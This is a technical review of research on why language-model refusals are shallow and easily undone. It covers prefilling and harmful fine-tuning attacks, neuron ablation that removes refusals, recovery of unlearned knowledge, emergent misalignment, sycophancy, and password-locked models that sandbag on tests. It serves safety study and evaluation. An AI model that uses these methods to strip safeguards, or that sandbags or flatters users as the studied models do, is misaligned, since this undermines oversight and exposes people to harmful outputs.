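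In one experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count letters in a string, from counting examples that were nearly all about the letter *a*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a*s and adding one. It did poorly on strings without this pattern, as one would expect if it had learned this shortcut.

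Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a*s and damaged the new ability. A linear probe could also recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's intermediate states, so the old computation was still running while the model gave a different answer. There is little evidence of this kind for refusals.

When retrained on the old task, the model reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count *b*s instead. That is only a third fewer steps, even though the probe and the removal test show that the model had kept the ability. When pretraining had included more examples about *b*, recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps.

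A test on more natural text gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained small story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One of these models then wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After both were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%.

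A wrapper has to be small and removable, but it does not have to suppress anything. In the counting task, the wrapper used the old result, so the new behavior depended on the model still counting *a*s, whereas a refusal has no obvious use for the details of the answer being withheld. If refusals are wrappers, removing a few components should bring the old behavior back without retraining. Experiments on refusal directions and safety neurons have largely found this, but gating would produce the same result. To show that a refusal is a wrapper around a working computation, researchers would have to find the content of the harmful answer in the model's activations while it refuses.

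### Safety in the first few tokens

Another explanation concerns positions in the response instead of parts of the network. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their base models along the text of harmful answers. At each token position $k$, they measured

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

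where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token in much the same way as the base model.

Prefilling experiments support this measurement. Llama-2-7B-chat almost never answered the harmful requests on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Starting the base models' responses with a refusal phrase had the opposite effect. The most effective phrase cut the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed just by making the model begin one.

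Harmful fine-tuning makes the model begin its answers with compliance instead of refusal. An aligned model gives the first words of a compliant answer a very low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest on those words. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens.

To test whether these tokens are decisive, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the aligned model. After training on 100 harmful examples, attack success in Llama was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. In Gemma, it was 1.9% with the constraint and 81.6% without it. After harmless training on summarizing conversations, attack success in Llama was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were nearly as good.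 On grade-school mathematics, the constraint lowered Llama's accuracy by about four points, although ordinary training on that task had barely weakened its refusals. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals after harmless training even without the constraint.

These effects are large, but they don't establish the mechanism. A model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse, so any method that preserves the opening of the refusal will keep attack success low on ordinary requests. Prefilling the protected models' responses would show whether any safety behavior beyond the opening survived.

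Guo and colleagues ran a related test on models that had already lost their refusals, starting each response with an apology. In the Llama model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples, this cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1%, so the model had lost little more than the opening of its refusals. In the model with 256 extra examples, attack success fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. A change confined to the first tokens does not explain why that model often apologized and then helped anyway.

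Safety training may concentrate on early tokens because the base model needs no help with the later ones. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue a text in the way that it began. In the ideal case, after some position $t_c$,

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t}) > 1-\varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } t>t_c$$

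In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95, the first word gets a push of 0.98 and the later word 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that for small $\varepsilon$ both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later predictions close to the base model's.

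The measurements fit the ideal case only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the opening but levels off at around 0.5. Training therefore still pushes on later tokens at about half the maximum strength, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. However, much of the remaining uncertainty is probably about wording, and if so, these later updates would have little effect on whether the model refuses.

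Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text inserted in the middle of a refusal can turn the response into a harmful answer, so the weakness is not limited to the opening. The model still seems to represent the harm, but this often fails to change the next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmfulness becomes easier to read from a model's activations as a harmful response goes on, if researchers reinsert the text that marks the start of the assistant's turn and probe there.

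Either suppressing components or a gate could produce the change at the first tokens, so this explanation does not require a suppressing subset. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 suppressing neurons partly produce it. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that the damage from fine-tuning depends on token position and that supplying the opening of a refusal repairs most of it.

### Drift back toward pretraining

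A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes models elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behavior. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data and derive an approximate law:

$$N_{\text{pre}}\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx N_{\text{align}}\,\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

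If the pretraining data are 100,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches further.

The derivation assumes that the model is trained on all the data at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new examples, so old datasets may not keep an influence proportional to their size. The case for elasticity therefore depends mainly on experiments.

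In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning and collected responses from each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's responses gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But only the later version had already been in the state it was being trained toward. A model that retains traces of its recent training might show the same difference without any pull from pretraining.

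A second experiment varied how much safe data the models received before training on unsafe data. Models trained on more safe data started out safer, but their safety declined faster before leveling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as elasticity predicts. However, the unsafe examples themselves teach unsafe answers, so the experiment does not cleanly test what a model returns to without such training.

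Harmless fine-tuning is a better test, and the results of Guo and colleagues fit elasticity poorly. If extra alignment strengthened the tendency to return to the base model, models with 10,000 extra safety examples should have done worse than those with 256. They did better in both model families, and again when the researchers replaced Alpaca with another harmless dataset. General knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so under elasticity it should have been the best protected. Yet after all its weights were trained on 5,000 harmless examples, the original Llama model scored 28.0% on MMLU, close to guessing. That looks more like general damage than a return to the base model.

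*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives a similar rebound without giving the pretraining data any special role. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest case, where an update on one prompt carries over fully to others, the change at one token position is proportional to

$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[-\pi^+\sum_i (q_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i (q_i^-)^2+\sum_i (q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i\Big]$$

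Here $\pi^+$ is the probability that the response will be aligned, and $\pi^-=1-\pi^+$. The probabilities of token $i$ within aligned and other responses are $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$, and $p_i$ is its probability in the training data. The last sum is the pull of the data, and the first two make up the rebound, which pushes the model away from whatever it currently does most.

A sum of squares is close to 1 when responses nearly always use the same token and small when they vary, so uniform responses produce a stronger rebound. Refusals are very uniform. Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If $\pi^+$ is 0.9 and the two sums of squares are 0.9 and 0.2, the rebound is −0.81 + 0.02 = −0.79, which pushes the model strongly away from refusing.

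The formula applies in both directions, so a model that almost always misbehaves in the same way should also be easy to change back. Elasticity, by contrast, predicts a return toward pretraining specifically. The researchers also found that a model relearns lost alignment faster than it first learned it. A pull toward pretraining alone does not explain this, because it would make relearning no easier than the original learning.

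Harmless fine-tuning can lead a model to give harmful answers even if its pretraining data contained none. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed all text that went from a harmful outcome to a drug that causes it, but kept text that described the drugs' side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the models still named a drug for 43.2% of requests to cause harm. The models must have produced these answers by reversing the links they had learned from drugs to effects, so "reverting to pretraining" cannot simply mean reproducing pretraining text.

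Elasticity and the rebound formula both describe changes in a model's outputs, so neither requires suppressing components. Researchers could test elasticity separately by examining behaviors unrelated to safety or the new data, such as how a chat model formats its answers. If elasticity holds, these behaviors should also drift toward those of the base model.

### Weights that safety shares with other abilities

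Refusals may also be collateral damage. Most of the units that matter for safety in Llama-2-7B-chat also matter for ordinary tasks, as Li and Kim found, so training that adjusts those units for a new task can disrupt refusals by accident. For a small update on ordinary data, the loss on refusals changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{safety}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safety}}\cdot g_{\text{ordinary}}$$

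where each $g$ is a gradient of the corresponding loss and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, their inner product is negative and refusals become less likely. No suppressing subset is necessary, only shared weights.

If this explanation is right, the choice of fine-tuning examples should matter. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues (2024) that supports this. They selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their gradients or internal representations, and found that fine-tuning on these examples degraded safety.

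Guo and colleagues tested the opposite selection, the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. With one ranking method, attack success in the three Llama models was 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With another method it was 62% to 71%, and in one model it was higher than with random selection. They conclude that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but are not its main cause. Their test can't exclude conflict altogether, since the 100 least conflicting examples may still conflict somewhat, and gradients change during training.

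Freezing safety-critical weights mostly fails to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals, as the earlier experiments showed. This is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning undoes refusals by overwriting those weights. Wei and colleagues also tried freezing smaller shares of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights. With ten harmless examples, freezing about 10% had almost no effect, and freezing 48% lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 34%. With 50 examples, freezing 48% left the rate unchanged at 91%. Freezing worked better for Li and Kim, who also froze the units that safety shares with other tasks, as the shared-weights explanation predicts.

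The failure of freezing is not evidence against a suppressing subset, because further training can undo refusals in two ways while that subset stays frozen. First, a frozen weight contributes the same amount only if it receives the same input, and training can change that input by changing the weights around it. Second, under cancellation, training can strengthen the promoting components until they outweigh the suppressing ones. In the earlier worked example, promoting components add 5 to the answering score and suppressing components subtract 8. If the suppressing components are frozen but the promoting contribution grows from 5 to 9, the score rises from −3 to +1 and the model answers.

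Guo and colleagues place the damage near the output, in the last feed-forward layers. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to changes in each weight matrix. After harmless fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output matrix, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But they computed sensitivity from gradients of the refusal's log probability, which are tiny when a refusal is nearly certain and usually grow as it becomes less likely. The increase may therefore be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause. This does not explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the damage may still be concentrated near the output.

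The patching experiment is weaker evidence for the location of the change. Copying the final layer's residual stream from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the difference in logits between the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word. Only the last normalization and the comparison with the vocabulary come after the final layer, so the patch would have restored nearly all of the margin wherever in the network the change began.

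### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Guo and colleagues also decoded the residual stream after each layer into scores for refusal and compliance words. In the aligned model, the refusal words overtook the compliance words in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal words still gained strength through the network, so fine-tuning did not erase the refusal signal, at least in that model.

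This suggests why harmless data can be enough to undo refusals. Every Alpaca example shows an assistant complying. Making compliant openings more likely after all requests therefore lowers the loss on the training data, and nothing in those data penalizes the same change on harmful requests. Adding 4 to the answering score on every prompt would raise a harmful request's score from −3 to +1 without weakening any suppressing component.

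Qi and colleagues (2023) suggested two possible causes: forgetting of the safety training and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Forgetting should weaken the refusal words, while tension should strengthen the compliance words. The decoded scores after 100 training examples fit the tension explanation better. Forgetting probably matters more after 5,000 examples, when Llama's general knowledge has also collapsed.

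Training examples that differ most from what the model would have written are likely to weaken refusals the most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that reversion comes disproportionately from examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are far from the target. This agrees with the earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that training on unfamiliar text changes many more parameters. A harmless dataset in an unfamiliar style may therefore be riskier than its content suggests.

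### Refusals come back quickly too

The speed with which harmful answers return does not show that the ability was active all along and merely outweighed, because refusals return just as easily. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both model families. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. If fast recovery proved that a behavior had been active but outweighed, the lost refusals must have been too. That is possible, and the decoded scores are weak evidence for it, but it does not follow from the speed of recovery.

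As with the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues, quick recovery is evidence against erasure, but it is consistent with cancellation, gating and dampening. Slow recovery is not reliable evidence of erasure either, since the counting model of Jain and colleagues needed two-thirds as much training as the comparison model to recover an ability that was demonstrably still running.

Tracking contributions during fine-tuning would help show whether training weakens the suppression of an already active ability or opens a gate that had kept the ability inactive. If the answering score is $s = P + N$, where $P$ is the promoting contribution and $N$ the suppressing one, the score changes by $\Delta P+\Delta N$. If training only weakened the suppression, $\Delta N$ would account for nearly all of the change, whereas if a gate opened, $P$ would rise from about zero. The decoded scores of Guo and colleagues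 cannot separate these cases, because the scores of compliance words rise both when promoting components contribute more and when suppressing components stop lowering them.

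## Behaviors other than refusal

If training usually works by setting components that suppress a behavior against components that promote it, trained behaviors other than refusal should show similar opposition.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. *Perturbation Probing* looked for it with the same signed neuron scores it used for refusal. It replaced the refusal gap with an agreement gap, the score of "No" minus the score of "Yes" at the start of the response, and compared prompts containing a true premise with prompts containing a false one.

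The most detailed results come from Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. The researchers asked it 30 factual questions and then challenged each answer by asking whether it was sure and suggesting a wrong alternative. The model abandoned its answer on 36.7% of the questions. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it kept every answer and replied that it was sure. With only 30 questions, the true rate of abandoned answers after ablation could be as high as 10%.

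The neurons had the opposite effect when the falsehood came from the user's first message, as in "The capital of France is London, right?" Without intervention, the model corrected the falsehood in 51.5% of 200 such prompts. Ablating 10 neurons reduced this share to zero, while doubling the neurons' effect raised it to 88%.

The researchers propose that these neurons make the model doubt whatever claim is already in the conversation. This doubt would lead the model to correct a user's false premise, but also to give in when the user disputes a correct answer the model has given.

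The results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing the neurons makes "Yes" a more likely opening because the researchers selected them for pushing toward "No" and away from "Yes". Opening with "Yes" helps the model when a user asks "Are you sure?" about a correct answer, but hurts it when the user states a false premise. In one published response, the ablated model agreed that London was the capital of France, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that France's capital is Paris. A few words into the response, the agreement gap favored "No" more strongly than in the intact model (4.02 against 1.24). The model had kept the fact, so the fall to zero may partly reflect how its responses opened. Under either explanation, strengthening the neurons should make the model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer.

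The researchers also describe the neurons as cooperative, because ablating two of them separately reversed one and two corrections, while ablating both together reversed five. This could also happen if the neurons' contributions simply add, without any interaction. Suppose the model corrects a false claim whenever some score is above zero, the score starts at +3, and each neuron contributes 2. Removing either neuron leaves the score at +1, so the model still corrects the claim, but removing both lowers it to −1 and the model no longer does.

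Sycophancy depended on such neurons to very different degrees across nine models. Ablating 200 of them reduced the agreement gap by 81% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 5% in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell by 30% and the model still corrected all 16 test prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the gap fell by 58%, although ablating the neurons selected for refusal had no effect, so a single model can evidently implement two trained behaviors in different ways.

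The researchers suggest that the two behaviors nonetheless share a direction, because the vector that separates "No" from "Yes" had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with the one that separates refusal openings from compliance openings. But both vectors come directly from the model's vocabulary, and "Yes" is a typical compliance opening, so some similarity would exist even if the two behaviors had no components in common.

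### Eight behaviors and a rule

Of eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B, only refusal and sycophancy depended on the neurons the method selected. For sycophancy, ablation reduced the agreement gap by 80%, though this figure may come from ablating 200 neurons instead of 50. The six unaffected behaviors were recalling facts, choosing a language, writing code, starting a chain of thought, recognizing arithmetic and calling software tools.

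This comparison is the basis for the researchers' rule that ablation works only where training opposed a pretrained tendency through the feed-forward layers. A pretrained model tends to comply and to agree, but there was no reason to train against its ability to recall facts.

The rule is plausible, but it rests on only two positive cases, and the researchers seem to have classified the behaviors after seeing the results. They list tool use as unopposed in one place and describe it as opposed, but controlled by attention, in another. Sycophancy is also an awkward example because people often prefer responses that agree with them, so training on human preferences may encourage it as well as discourage it. A fairer test would be to predict the results for new behaviors in advance. The researchers name some candidates, including verbosity and the suppression of made-up facts.

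One result outside Qwen does fit the cancellation account. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating the neurons selected for code made the model write more code, as if later training had added them to suppress a tendency learned in pretraining.

A behavior can also be easy to control even when ablation doesn't change it. Ablating up to 200 language neurons in Qwen3-4B produced no Chinese, but adding a language direction to the model's residual stream switched its answers from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Adding a language direction worked in only 3 of the 19 models tested.

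### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it give harmful responses to ordinary requests, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, Orgad and colleagues trained a model to give risky financial advice, and it suggested illegal street racing to a bored user.

One explanation involves persona features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a type of character. If narrow training strengthens the pattern for a reckless or malicious character, the model may act like that character on any subject.

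Orgad and colleagues asked whether the spread also depends on particular weights. They used the same three Llama and Qwen models in which they had located the weights behind harmful answers, and three kinds of harmful training data: bad medical advice, dangerous sports and risky investments. For each kind, they used the same pruning procedure to remove the weights that most supported the harmful responses, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the harmful data.

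The pruned models developed much less emergent misalignment in every combination of model and data. A response counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training subject. Pruning weights identified from one subject usually also reduced emergent misalignment after training on another, as one would expect if the subjects draw on a shared persona.

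The pruned models still learned the harmful behavior on the training subject, so pruning did not reduce its spread simply by preventing learning. Orgad and colleagues had another model rate how strongly 1,000 responses on that subject showed the behavior, from 0 to 10. The average was at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was high, and nearly the same with and without pruning. Removing random weights of similar size did not reduce the spread. Removing the weights behind harmful answers to direct requests reduced it only occasionally and by much less, so emergent misalignment depends on a different set of weights. Pruning had some side effects, including a marked loss of coding ability in Qwen2.5-14B in one condition.

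Oddly, the models learned to give harmful answers on the training subject even though the researchers had pruned weights chosen because they supported those answers. Perhaps fine-tuning rebuilt what pruning had removed, but only for the subject the training data covered.

The weights were in place before the harmful training, so the aligned model must already have contained something that this training used. It could have been a harmful persona that other components held in check, but the weights might instead have served an unrelated function and been easy to repurpose. To show cancellation, researchers would have to measure what these weights contribute to the aligned model's ordinary responses and then find other components that offset that contribution.

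### Recovery after unlearning

In the previous cases, suppression was a possible side effect of training. Unlearning aims to make a model lose specific knowledge, such as private data or hazardous information, while keeping everything else. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that never saw the data. Most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

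The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the data to be forgotten. The second penalizes losing other abilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Unlearning allows a cleaner test of hidden knowledge than refusal does. When harmful fine-tuning brings back harmful answers, some of the content may come from the new examples. But if a model recovers a forgotten fact after training on data that do not contain it, the fact must have remained in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that this kind of training recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method that largely preserved the model's other abilities.

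Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied the strength of unlearning. They applied 100 successive unlearning requests to the model Yi-6B, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. Their method only raises the loss on the data to be forgotten. They then briefly retrained the model on those data. The table compares three strengths, and its last column gives the average distance the model's activations had moved before retraining.

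| Unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten data, before and after retraining | Accuracy on other data, before and after retraining | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| Weak | 16.8%, 80.8% | 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6 |
| Medium | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5 |
| Strong | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 133.2 |

The recovery in the first column of results is not conclusive, because retraining on the forgotten data could have taught the model that material again. The second column is more convincing, because accuracy on the other data also returned to normal even though the retraining did not include them. In the first two cases, a model that had almost stopped working still contained most of what it needed. Strong unlearning permanently damaged performance on the other data as well as the forgotten data. The size of the shift in activations predicted which models would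 recover. Accuracy before retraining did not, because it had collapsed in all three cases.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues could not permanently remove the target knowledge without wrecking the model, and 10% of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that existing methods tend to be either reversible or too destructive.

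Xu and colleagues found one possible exception, a method that changes only selected influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten data from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The method also lowered accuracy on other data from 65.5% to 51.4%. The test was easier to pass because the retraining included no forgotten data, and different retraining data might have recovered more accuracy.

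Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this choice can matter a great deal. They used a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. After making it unlearn ten of them, they tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They retrained some copies on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and other copies on questions about different authors' full names.

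Training on questions about different authors consistently recovered more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the ten authors. With one unlearning method, the questions about different authors recovered names after a few updates, while those about the ten authors recovered none even after many. This happened even though the questions and answers about the ten authors often contained the forgotten names. Unlearning seems to have suppressed a form of answer, "The author's full name is...", more than the link between an author and a name. Training on that form with other names removed the suppression.

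Harmless examples seem to weaken refusals in much the same way. The experiment also shows that failed retraining is poor evidence of erasure, since the same model can seem to have lost or kept the facts depending on the examples used to retrain it. However, these models learned the invented facts through fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier benchmark, which had concluded that training on text about a related subject restores the most knowledge. The benchmark had used more training updates for the related text. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well. The benchmark measures how closely the wording matches the original answers, so a high score is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than a model producing an exact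 name.

Studies of activations also find that much of the knowledge survives unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that it remains in a model's hidden states after unlearning has suppressed it in the output. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that retraining mainly reverses the changes unlearning made along the dominant directions of the activations. Like the quick return of harmful answers, these results are evidence against erasure but do not identify how the knowledge was suppressed.

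### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out how reliable such tests are, researchers need a model that is known to have a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there, so a method that fails to find it without the password has given a false negative.

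Fine-tuning without the password usually recovered the hidden performance well. For coding and mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject also unlocked performance in others. Small transformers trained on an artificial task needed two to four times as many examples if they had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on how the ability was suppressed, not only on how much of it remains.

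Fine-tuning can also fail. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on password-locked versions of Mistral. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) Some of the models had also undergone circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts their internal activations when the password is missing. The table shows accuracy without the password.

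| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For the locked models, putting five examples in the prompt revealed much more ability than fine-tuning did. For the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning revealed about twice as much as the examples did. A researcher who used only one method would have seriously underestimated at least one of these models. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that injecting noise consistently improved a locked Mistral-7B, but later tests on other locked models found almost no benefit.

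Those later tests come from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, who studied eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the direction $v$ along which activations with and without the password differ on average, then set the activations' position along it to a chosen value $t$:

$$h' = h - v\,(v^\top h) + t\,v$$

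Directional ablation, the standard way of removing a refusal direction, is the special case $t=0$. When Le and colleagues instead set $t$ to the average value it takes when the password is present, they recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy in every model. Ablation recovered 6% to 101%, with the lowest recovery in the largest model.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show why ablation can miss an ability that is fully present. Along $v$, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy rose mostly around +31, about 61% of the way between them, but ablation sets the position to zero, which is only 29% of the way. Ablating a refusal direction could fail in the same way, because nothing guarantees that zero corresponds to a model without safety training.

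Le and colleagues call the lock a thresholded gate because accuracy stayed low and then rose steeply as they increased $t$. But accuracy, like a refusal rate, can jump even when the underlying scores change smoothly, so the steep rise does not establish gating in the strict sense. The password rules out erasure of the ability but does not distinguish among the other three accounts.

Circuit-breaking produced the clearest false negatives. In one circuit-broken model, no method Le and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden accuracy, yet the password still unlocked nearly all of it. In another, setting the position along $v$ seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the chosen letter. When the model wrote freely, recovery was only 35%, and much of the text was incoherent.

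These results apply unevenly to safety training. If a method recovers an ability without teaching it, the model already had that ability, regardless of what suppressed it. Failure to recover an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because methods repeatedly failed on models that certainly had the ability.

A method that works on password locks may also fail on refusals because the suppression takes a different form. Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted to grade-school science unlocked hazardous knowledge in models with the same kind of lock. But when they induced underperformance with a prompt instead of fine-tuning, the direction they found was nearly perpendicular to the fine-tuned one, and using it on a fine-tuned lock recovered almost nothing. Reinforcement learning produced a third direction. They did not test suppression that nobody had built in.

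Unlike ordinary safety training, password-locking also maintains the ability it teaches the model to hide, because half of its data show the model performing the task well. Safety training gives the model no practice at giving harmful answers, so nothing in it would prevent that ability from slowly deteriorating. Researchers can therefore use password-locked models to measure how well a test detects hidden abilities, but not to estimate how much harmful capability usually remains after safety training.

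## What suppression implies for robustness

If a model's refusal depends on a few components that suppress a harmful capability without removing it, disturbing those components could easily break the model's safety. Whether it does depends on how strongly the model favors refusing and on what disturbs the components.

### Testing the premises

Evidence from a wide range of model sizes supports the first premise. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports how often eight models refused 100 harmful prompts before and after the researchers ablated 0.1% of the feed-forward activations.

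| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 78% | 8% |

The largest models were no more resistant than the small ones, although 0.1% of a large model contains many more neurons. The researchers describe the altered models' responses as coherent and useful, but their scores for Llama fit this description poorly. Refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models, while StrongREJECT scores, which also reflect how useful a harmful answer is, rose by only 6%. In the Qwen models, refusals fell by 67 points and the scores rose by 31%. Many of the requests that the Llama models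 stopped refusing must have received something other than a useful harmful answer.

Other models do not fit the premise. The neurons that *Perturbation Probing* selected had no effect on refusal in either Gemma-2 or Gemma-4, though the method may have missed the right ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a model in which no single attention head or layer was necessary for refusal and broader ablation produced gibberish.

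The second premise is mostly sound. Earlier experiments showed that aligned models keep the relevant facts and can still write harmful answers, although alignment may change which weights they use to do so. The third premise is too vague to test until we specify who or what is disturbing the model. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because it also depends on the margin by which the model refuses.

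### Small circuits and small margins

Suppose the refusal gap $F$ is a sum of contributions $c_i$. If a researcher removes a set $S$ of components and the others do not react, the model still favors refusing as long as

$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i < F$$

The number of components in $S$ does not appear in this condition. What counts is how much they contribute compared with the margin.

The refusal neurons in Qwen models illustrate the difference. *Perturbation Probing* reports a refusal gap of about 16 after alignment, and ablating 50 neurons cut the gap by 64%. A 64% cut from 16 would leave about 5.8, so the model would still refuse. The two figures seem to come from different Qwen models, so 5.8 is only an illustration. Ablating more neurons brought diminishing returns. On 200 prompts not used to find the neurons, ablating 20 neurons cut the gap by 40% and ablating 200 cut it by 71%, which would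 leave about 4.6 of the original 16.

A smaller margin still matters when a model samples its words at random. If the gap between two single tokens is $F$, the refusal token is $e^F$ times as probable as the compliance token. The odds of refusal are about 9 million to 1 when $F$ is 16 and about 320 to 1 when it is 5.8. At the smaller gap, if these were the only two tokens and every attempt were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one compliant opening about 27% of the time. A compliant opening does not always lead to a harmful answer, but a model that still refuses in a single test can have become much less reliable over many.

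Conversely, a model can have no small circuit to attack and still be easy to push into answering. Suppose ten thousand components each contribute 0.0001 to a total gap of 1 in favor of refusing. Removing any 50 of them would shrink the gap by only 0.005, but a rewording of the request that added 1.5 in favor of complying would end the refusal.

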